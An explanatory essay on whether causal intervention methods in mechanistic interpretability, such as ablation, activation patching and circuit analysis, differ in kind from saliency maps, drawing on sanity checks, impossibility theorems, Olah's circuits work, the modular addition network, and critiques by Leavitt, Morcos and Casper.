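# Do causal intervention methods differ in kind from saliency explanations?

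## What saliency maps and causal interventions are, and why they are compared

Saliency maps and causal interventions are two families of methods for explaining the behaviour of artificial neural networks. A saliency map takes one input, such as a photograph, and scores each part of it by how much it mattered to the network's output. An intervention changes something in the input or inside the network and records the effect on the output. Researchers developed saliency maps mainly for image classifiers in the 2010s. Research on the insides of networks developed over the same period, and since 2020 much of it has been called "mechanistic interpretability". The researchers who adopted that name presented their work as different from saliency, but others doubt that the difference is so large. Judging this disagreement requires knowing how the methods work and how saliency maps performed when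 researchers tested them.

### A network as layers of activations

A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers $x$ (the brightness of each pixel in an image, or vectors standing for the tokens, the word fragments, of a text) and returns another list, for example a score for each class the image might belong to. In its simplest form it computes the result in $L$ layers:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad f(x) = h_L .$$

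The numbers in each $h_\ell$ are the network's activations. Each layer multiplies the previous activations by weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Anyone who has the weights can read and overwrite every activation, but nobody can tell what the activations stand for just by looking at them, which is why people call these systems black boxes.

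### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed for each image a map of the areas that counted towards a given class. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, credit that work with the term "saliency map". The basic version is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

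Each entry in a saliency map gives the rate at which the score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$.

Gradients mislead where a function has flattened out. Take a function of one number that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because $x$ is large. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by choosing a baseline input $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any signal (often a black image) and adding up gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

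$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the result is 1, the full rise of the function. In general, the scores of all the input parts add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. SHAP, another widely used method, has the same property. It uses an idea from game theory, averaging how much the output changes when a feature is added to the others in different orders.

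Some early methods used no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed, to find which parts mattered. This gives each region of that one image a score, so the result is a saliency map in the ordinary sense, and the procedure that produces it is an intervention on the input.

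### Interventions inside the network

Suppose a language model reads the sequence A B A B A and predicts B. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained such predictions through "induction heads", a type of attention head. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, draws in information from other positions. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this case to illustrate what a mechanistic explanation is.

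*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. If ablating one head sharply lowers the model's confidence in B and ablating another barely changes it, then the prediction depended on the first head and, as far as this test can show, not on the second.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the same component's value on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the model on A C A C A, where the natural continuation is C, saves one head's output, and inserts it into the run on A B A B A. If the prediction shifts from B towards C, the head was carrying information about which letter comes next. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and the other by Geiger and colleagues.

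A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces the full model's performance on one narrow task. In the induction case, the circuit consists of heads that search for an earlier A, heads that attend to the token after it, and the connections between them.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. One feature might be active almost only on DNA sequences, and a researcher would then label it a DNA feature.

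A *replacement model* is a more readable model, trained to imitate parts of the original, which researchers analyse in its place. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the analysis might produce a diagram in which a feature for Dallas feeds into a feature for Texas, which feeds into the answer Austin. This diagram directly describes the replacement model, and only indirectly the original.

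### How saliency fared under test

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a real image classifier looks like, so for years researchers judged the maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two randomization tests that don't require a correct map. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map at each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for it. The networks ranged from small digit classifiers to Inception v3, a large network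 trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

| Method | How it scores the input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
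| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | Gradient, or averaged gradient, multiplied by the input | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of Inception, and ranking the pixels by the absolute size of their scores still gave an order similar to the original. When they took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline persisted because methods like integrated gradients multiply something by the input, so the input's own shape shows up in the result. A handwritten digit on a black background will look like a digit after multiplication by almost anything. An edge detector, which involves no trained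 network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and whether a method fails depends on the task. *Sanity Checks* was meant as a step towards better evaluation, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built on it by using engineered images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On those images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either method. *Sanity Checks* (2018) still shows that a map can look convincing even when it owes nothing to training, and that inspecting it by eye will not reveal this.

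A separate line of work changed the image and left the network alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to a photograph that kept the predicted label but altered the map as much as possible. In one case they moved the highlighted region from a truck to the cloud above it. Even when they raised or lowered each pixel's value at random, by an amount too small to notice, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average over 512 images and for each of the three methods they tried. They note, however, that the gradient map correctly reflects the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the two maps differ because those sensitivities differ.

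Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how to alter an image to produce a chosen saliency map. They used gradient descent to adjust the image, minimizing both the distance between its map and a target map and the change in the network's output. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and gave another image a map spelling out that the explanation had been manipulated. The method worked against six kinds of saliency map and on four network architectures. No classification changed, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth. They attribute the weakness to curvature, because the set of inputs that share an output bends sharply in ReLU networks, so a small step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function while computing the map made the maps considerably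 harder to manipulate.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a different type of result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, about what a user can infer from a map even when nobody has tampered with anything. It applies to methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete (in the sense given above) and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

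Fix an input, one feature of it, and an interval around that feature's value. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model inside the interval, say that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. She may use any decision rule she likes, as long as it looks only at the attribution. Call the rule's specificity the probability that it correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity the probability that it correctly rejects it, each for the least favourable model. Then

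$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality. The theorem requires that the baseline include some values outside the interval and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, as the class of modest-sized ReLU networks is.

The proof is easy to follow for a model that depends on only one feature. In that case, completeness and linearity fix the feature's score at $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Changing the function only outside the interval the user is asking about can give this average any value, so a model that rises within the interval and one that falls within it can receive the same score.

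The theorem describes the worst case over all models of the class, and it does not cover every method. The plain gradient perfectly answers whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the feature, while complete and linear methods remain subject to the bound. Linear models are also exempt from the bound. Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. On eight standard datasets, they computed the right answers by querying the network on many altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and at telling whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods could do better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The researchers recommend defining the question first and then querying the model repeatedly, which amounts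 to intervening on the input.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Saliency methods remain in wide use, and researchers now routinely test them against earlier criticism. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, applies the layer-by-layer randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues and reports that its maps change as they should. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field up to early 2025 and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as a baseline, a path or a way of perturbing inputs, and that a map is meaningful only relative to them. They also report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which different methods' explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

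SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the two requirements in Bilodeau's theorem, and the problem it identifies follows from their meeting them. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate the theorem when they paraphrase it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, comes closer to that paraphrase. It shows that when input features are collinear, so that one can largely stand in for another, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete together. Neither theorem is about activations or circuits.

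### Where the word "mechanistic" comes from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" when interpretability mostly meant saliency. He had worked at Google Brain and then led interpretability research at OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the term's first public use to March 2020, in a series of online articles about circuits in image classifiers. They quote Olah as later recalling that a senior colleague, put off by saliency maps, had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. By 2021, when his group had moved to Anthropic, its stated aim was to reverse engineer networks much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program.

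The word has since spread well beyond that contrast. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses:

- The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate representations.
- The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not.
- The narrow cultural sense covers whatever comes out of the community that formed around the term, many of whose members arrived from AI safety and published on blogs and forums.
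- The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, above all on language models.

Only the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" contrasts clearly with saliency. Covering part of an image is causal but falls outside this sense, because the experiment does not intervene on the network's internal representations. Under the broad technical sense the contrast nearly disappears, since GradCAM also reads activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that the mechanistic community has returned to gradient-based attribution to find which components matter. Whether "mechanistic" methods differ from saliency therefore depends on which sense is meant, and the comparison here uses the narrow technical one.

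### What a difference "in kind" could be

One proposed difference is that interventions are causal and saliency maps are associational. Sarpong and Commey classify all gradient-based methods as associational because the scores are relative to a reference distribution and reveal the effect of changing a feature only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Whether this distinction holds depends largely on whether the causes in question are in the world or in the network. A doctor cannot learn from a medical classifier's gradient whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would prevent disease, but she can learn how the classifier's output responds to a small enough change in that input. If ablation and patching have a causal advantage, it has to come from making larger changes, and from making them at chosen places inside the network.

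Another possible difference is scope. A saliency map concerns one input, while a circuit is supposed to account for a behaviour wherever it occurs. Induction heads, for example, should explain the model's behaviour on every text with a repeated pattern, including untested ones. Olah's case for the contrast relies on this difference, since the space of possible inputs is far too large to explore one point at a time. But a single patching experiment also runs on particular inputs, and generalising from them to all other inputs needs an argument.

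The last possible difference is in how an explanation can fail. Guided Backpropagation produced plausible pictures of birds for a network with random weights, and it took a separate test to reveal the problem because nothing in the pictures showed it. By contrast, the claim that a certain head carries the letter B implies that patching the head will change the prediction, and the experiment may show that it does not.

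## The case that causal methods differ in kind

### Reading the weights instead of surveying the inputs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Even if each number could only be 0 or 1, there would be $2^{150528}$ possible photographs, so nobody can find out what an image classifier does by trying them all. Chris Olah argues in his June 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that every approach to interpretability needs a way around this problem, which he calls the curse of dimensionality. One way is to study toy networks whose inputs are simple enough to understand completely. Another is to study how a network behaves close to a single input, which Olah says is roughly what saliency maps do.

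Olah's own answer compares networks to software. A programmer who has only a program's compiled machine instructions can still work out what it does over a range of inputs far too large to test, because she can read the finite list of instructions instead of trying the inputs. A network's weights are finite too. The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and Olah notes that people often manage to understand those eventually. He expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, with no standard recipe and no short answers.

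One objection is that a classifier only has to make sense on realistic photographs, a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. Olah once favoured this view, but he now replies that realistic photographs still vary in a huge number of ways, since any object could enter any scene from any side.

The comparison with software also shows what someone would need to know to read a network's weights. Weights correspond to a program's instructions and activations to its memory. An instruction like y = x + 5 can't be understood without knowing what x and y stand for, so a reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables. Olah concludes that finding the equivalent of variables in a network's activations is arguably the central task of the field.

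If Olah's programme succeeds, its explanations will differ in scope from saliency maps, because the same weights process every input. But this is an argument for reading weights and doesn't involve interventions, which are useful to Olah for checking whether a reading of the weights is correct.

### Claims small enough to refute

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compare their study of circuits to the first use of the microscope. Microscopes made zoology more precise, but they also gave biologists cells to study. Olah and colleagues suggest that features and circuits could be new objects of study in the same way.

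They also thought that circuits would allow a stricter standard of evidence. Researchers had no agreed way to judge interpretability work, and the tests they did use mostly measured whether a method was useful rather than whether its results were true. Networks are so complicated that it is hard to make true statements about a whole one, but a statement about a few neurons and the weights between them is much easier to check. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if she edits its weights.

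Their main example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seem to detect curves. Each neuron prefers curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues checked this in seven ways:

- They adjusted an image until it excited a neuron as much as possible, and the result was a picture of curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that excited the neuron strongly contained curves at the expected angle.
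- Artificial drawings of curves excited it only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it much.
- When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually went quiet and the next one in the family took over.
- The weights leading into the neuron showed how it works. It adds up signals from simpler curve detectors placed along the arc, and detectors for the opposite orientation count against it.
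- The later neurons that read its output respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
- They set all the weights by hand, following their own account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

Each of these checks could have failed. A neuron that responded to fur, for example, should have kept firing as the photograph turned. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that something else may occasionally excite the neurons, and that they don't know what many of the smaller weights do. They had also not yet tried the weight-editing test on another of their circuits, which recognises dog heads facing left or right. They write that their rigorous claims about circuits cover far less than claims about a model's overall behaviour, but they hope the larger claims will turn out to break down into smaller ones.

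### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The paper doesn't apply these conditions to saliency maps, but its examples make it fairly clear that the maps would not qualify.

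| Condition | What it asks for | An explanation that fails | A saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | An account of the network itself, apart from the software around it | Explaining a chatbot by the reasoning it writes out | Passes |
| Ontic | Entities that really exist in the network | A pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed it | Mostly passes, since pixels and gradients are real, though a baseline is the researcher's choice |
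| Causal-mechanistic | A step-by-step chain from cause to effect, with no gaps | Ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks | Fails |
| Falsifiable | Predictions that a test could contradict | A story that fits any result | Depends on the claim that comes with it |

The causal-mechanistic condition most clearly separates causal methods from saliency explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate it with a metal rod that expands when heated. Citing the law that all metals expand when heated doesn't give a mechanism, but saying that the atoms vibrate more and therefore sit further apart does. A saliency map connects the pixels to the class score and leaves out everything in between, even when the map comes from an intervention, like the ones Zeiler and Fergus made by covering parts of an image. If covering a dog's face lowers the score for "dog", we learn that the face mattered, but not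 what the network did with it.

Falsifiability separates the two families less well. In their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rate even a crude grouping of a network's inputs into clusters as falsifiable, because anyone can check how well the clusters predict what the network does. By that standard a gradient map is falsifiable too, since it predicts how the score will respond to a tiny change in a pixel. But people usually draw a different conclusion from the map, such as that the network recognises a bird by its beak, and the map gives no prediction about that.

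Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the definition's model-level condition a historical accident, because researchers could just as well look for mechanisms in a whole system of models and tools. They also don't mean "mechanistic" as praise, and they think it plausible that other kinds of interpretability will prove useful in practice.

### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Their definition goes with a stricter idea of what it means for an explanation to be faithful. In the notation used earlier, a network turns an input $x$ into activations $h_1(x), \dots, h_L(x)$, the last of which is its output. An explanation detailed enough to run as a program makes its own prediction, $s_\ell(x)$, for each layer. It is *behaviourally faithful* over some set of inputs $D$ if the outputs agree:

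$$s_L(x) \approx h_L(x) \quad \text{for } x \in D .$$

It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that every intermediate step agrees as well:

$$s_\ell(x) \approx h_\ell(x) \quad \text{for } x \in D \text{ and every layer } \ell .$$

Suppose one program multiplies by looking up the answer in a table and another by repeated addition. They agree on every output, so an account of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second, but it is false about how the second works. A saliency map can't be wrong in this way because it has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's.

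Besides matching every step of the network's computation, a good explanation has to be much shorter than that computation and use terms that people can follow. A complete record of every multiplication in the network matches perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record always exists and usually helps no one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. They argue that if an explanation predicts a network's activations at each layer, and the network responds to interventions as the explanation implies, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong about the network's real steps. Their example of an explanation that does this well is one for a small network that learned to add. They note that other mechanistic explanations do worse when researchers check them layer by layer.

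### A network that learned to add

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Its single layer had four attention heads followed by 512 ordinary neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but nearly all the test pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

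Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle at several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. The claimed steps are as follows.

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, places $a$ and $b$ on a circle by computing $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two rotations. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ as the two angles, the addition formulas of trigonometry give the cosine and sine of their sum, $w_k(a+b)$:

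$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights rotate back by $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds the results over its frequencies to get a score for each $c$, and the highest score is its answer:

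$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \quad \alpha_k > 0 .$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here happens only when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high. At $k = 14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. At $k = 35$ the same answer scores $-0.990$, so adding the two cosines rules it out. An answer off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies, but it scores $-0.56$ at a third, $k = 52$.

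Much of the evidence comes straight from the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the neurons to the answer scores depended on just ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When they subtracted those ten directions from the weights, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the original size.

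Next they looked at what the neurons compute along those ten directions. If the network follows the algorithm, each direction should hold $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ for its own frequency. Those single terms accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation. This tests a middle step of the explanation, so it bears on explanatory faithfulness and goes beyond getting the sums right. The account was less complete for individual neurons, where a single-frequency formula explained over 85% of the variation for 433 of the 512.

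### Interventions on the adding network

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with what the algorithm implied should be there and measured the loss, the training penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
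| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ parts of the neurons' activations | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove every frequency except the key five from the answer scores | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Replacing the neurons' activations with formulas barely changed the network's performance, and removing everything the algorithm does not use improved it. Removing the ten directions made the network worse than random guessing. If the ten directions had been only part of the mechanism, keeping them alone should have hurt performance, and if the network had a backup elsewhere, removing them should have hurt less. The test in the last row is weaker evidence about the mechanism because it changes the answer scores after the network has computed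 them.

The explanation also led to a finding about training. A network that has memorised its answers should spread them over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should do little harm, whereas a network that uses the algorithm should fail without them. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured how well the network did on its training pairs without those five frequencies at different points in training. For the first 1,400 passes it didn't depend on them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it depended on them more and more, although its ordinary loss on both training and unseen pairs stayed flat. Its performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only after that, as it lost the memorised answers. The algorithm had been forming for thousands of passes before the usual measurements showed it. However, the researchers had to know the finished network's frequencies to see this, and they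 say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

Four more networks that started from different random weights gave similar results. Each used its own set of three or four frequencies, and removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. The account fits some other training setups less well. For a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosine formula explained only 63.9% of the variation in the answer scores. With one form of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, it explained between 71% and 74%.

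A saliency map of this network would score only two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and both matter in any network that adds correctly, so the map couldn't distinguish rotation from a table of memorised answers or from other methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found networks that solve the same task by a different algorithm, which they named "pizza" as opposed to the "clock" described above, and networks that run more than one algorithm in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews this literature, changing the training settings was enough to change the mechanism. So Nanda and colleagues' explanation is true of the networks they examined, but we can't assume it holds for another network just because that network also adds correctly.

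### What large models would require

The adding network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues tried them all. Olah counts studying toy networks like this one among the ways of avoiding the curse of dimensionality. The example therefore shows that researchers can read a network's weights correctly when they can check the result on every input. Olah's argument holds only if they can also do so when there are too many inputs to check.

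Size is also a practical obstacle. Nanda and colleagues write that analyzing one small network, which solves its task with a single circuit, took a great deal of manual work. They think researchers will need to automate the analysis for larger models, which use more and bigger circuits to solve much harder tasks.

A causal explanation also needs units that people can understand. For modular addition, these units are cosines, which anyone who knows trigonometry can recognise. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that this use of Fourier transforms is specific to modular addition. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 different connections, and nobody can read it as one instruction.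 Olah and colleagues also found a car-detecting neuron whose signal the next layer spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They suspect that networks do this to save space, since cars and dogs rarely appear together.

In 2022 Olah wrote that being able to split activations into understandable parts "seems essential for the success of mechanistic interpretability", but he still regarded this as an unsolved problem. He also said he had no satisfying definition of a feature. A definition limited to what people can put into words leaves out anything that networks represent and people don't understand, while one that allows any function of the input counts an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats as a feature. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find the right parts, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers who use them have already assumed that features are sparse and correspond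 to directions in activation space. They argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because no method can separate the factors behind a set of data without one.

They add that whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, and both have to choose how to measure precision. An explanation of a model may also be of little help in understanding a product built from it, for example when several copies of the model work together or the model relies on outside tools.

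Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one, either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how Chughtai, Chan and Nanda and another research group analysed the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose further criteria for choosing between such explanations, including simplicity and how well an explanation carries over to new cases. They see most promise in turning an explanation into a mathematical proof of how well the model performs, where a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make this method work for much larger models.

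Finally, people have to be able to understand the structure inside large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything that matters for an intelligent system's behaviour, provided its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. In its weak version, the same holds for most of what matters. People might need memory aids, tools and plenty of time, and they might have to learn new concepts from the model. The assumption fails if large models rely heavily on alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for concepts that affect a model's behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. They leave the class of complexity to be defined in later work, and they offer no argument that either version is true. They write that researchers in the field should consider working on something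 else if someone disproves the weak version.

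## The case that they repeat saliency's unvalidated steps

### The parity argument

To make a saliency map, a researcher has to decide what to compare the input with, how to estimate the effect of each part of the input, and how to interpret the resulting map. None of these decisions follows from the network itself.

The choice of comparison input can reverse the result. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. In a photograph of a perfectly black cat on a perfectly white sofa, a black baseline gives the whole score to the sofa and a white baseline gives it all to the cat.

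The estimate can also be wrong. Lee (2022) explains in lecture slides that the gradient replaces a function with its tangent line, and that gradient times input approximates the effect of setting the input to zero. For the function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, this approximation gives 0 at $x = 2$, although setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1. Finally, the map can be misinterpreted. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in it may conclude that the network relied on the bird's shape, but Guided Backpropagation produces the same outline for random weights.

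Mechanistic explanations involve similar decisions. Suppose a component outputs the value 5 on every input and later layers rely on it. If a researcher replaces its activation with zero, the network breaks and the component looks important. If she replaces it with its average over many inputs, the average is also 5, so nothing changes and the component looks irrelevant. She also has to choose the units, such as neurons, attention heads or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and she may analyse a replacement model that only approximates the original. Finally, a person or a language model writes a label such as "DNA".

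| Decision | Saliency map | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare with | A baseline, such as a black image | A value to insert, such as zero, an average, or an activation from another input |
| What to use in place of the full network | A tangent line, or an average of several | A chosen set of units, or a replacement model |
| What the result means | A person finds the map plausible | A person or a language model writes a label |

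Researchers demanded independent tests of saliency maps because nobody knew the right map and wrong ones could look just as good. Nobody knows the right circuit for a large language model either, and a tidy circuit diagram can be as persuasive as a heat map. So if the decisions behind saliency maps needed independent validation, those behind mechanistic explanations do too.

This doesn't show that any mechanistic explanation is false, only that a method still needs testing even if it is called causal. The pairing in the second row of the table is also looser than the others, because a researcher who ablates a component runs the altered network and records what it does, with no approximation. She does approximate when she uses a replacement model.

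### Unchecked intuition

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers who use saliency methods or study single neurons too often assume that a method reflects something important about the network and that the examples shown are typical. They trace the problems with saliency to this habit.

They point out that few studies check whether saliency maps help people, though that is the maps' purpose. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed people saliency maps for a network that answers questions about images, the maps didn't help them predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that saliency maps only slightly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output on new images.

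Researchers often present the image that excites a neuron most, but that image can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static, where a search for the neuron's ideal image may return a plain grey square that looks nothing like static. Semantic labels can mislead too. Donnelly and Roegiest removed a neuron well known for tracking whether a text was positive or negative, and the network could still tell positive from negative text almost as well. Morcos and colleagues found that networks whose neurons responded selectively to one class of image did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse.

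Removing a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron, because it learned its task with the neuron in place. To test whether networks need selective neurons, Leavitt and Morcos went beyond ablation and trained networks with a penalty on them. The networks could mostly do their tasks without selective neurons, and some performed better.

They propose stating in advance what an intervention should do. It is vague to claim that selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. A strong hypothesis would be that if a network depends on curve-selective neurons, ablating them should lower its accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective they are. The researcher should then compare the drop with the effect of removing a direction that represents curves across many neurons, in case the network spreads the information out.

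Leavitt and Morcos object to relying on neurons that look meaningful but that nobody has perturbed. Their remedy is to intervene, so their paper gives little support to the view that causal methods are no better validated than saliency. Olah and colleagues' seven checks on the curve detectors already met part of this standard of testing by intervention.

### Usefulness as the test

Stephen Casper set out his criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts he began in February 2023. He asks whether a method helps an engineer do something better than the alternatives would.

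The fourth post, *EIS IV* (2023), describes a test of saliency methods in which Casper and his coauthors knew the right answer. They used image classifiers with a trojan, which are networks trained to react in a particular way whenever a small pattern appears in the image. A perfect saliency map would mark only that pattern. The team ran 16 saliency methods from a standard software library and measured, pixel by pixel, how far each map was from the perfect one. Most methods usually came closer than an edge detector, but only one consistently came closer than a blank map. The other 15 almost always did worse than the blank map.

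Casper acknowledges that a saliency map can be informative without beating a blank one. If the pattern covers 2% of the image, a blank map is wrong about only 2% of the pixels, so a map that correctly highlights the pattern will still lose if it also gives a score of 0.05 to every other pixel. He also notes that a map with a single highlighted pixel in the right place would win. The only method that consistently beat the blank map was Zeiler and Fergus's, which intervenes on the input.

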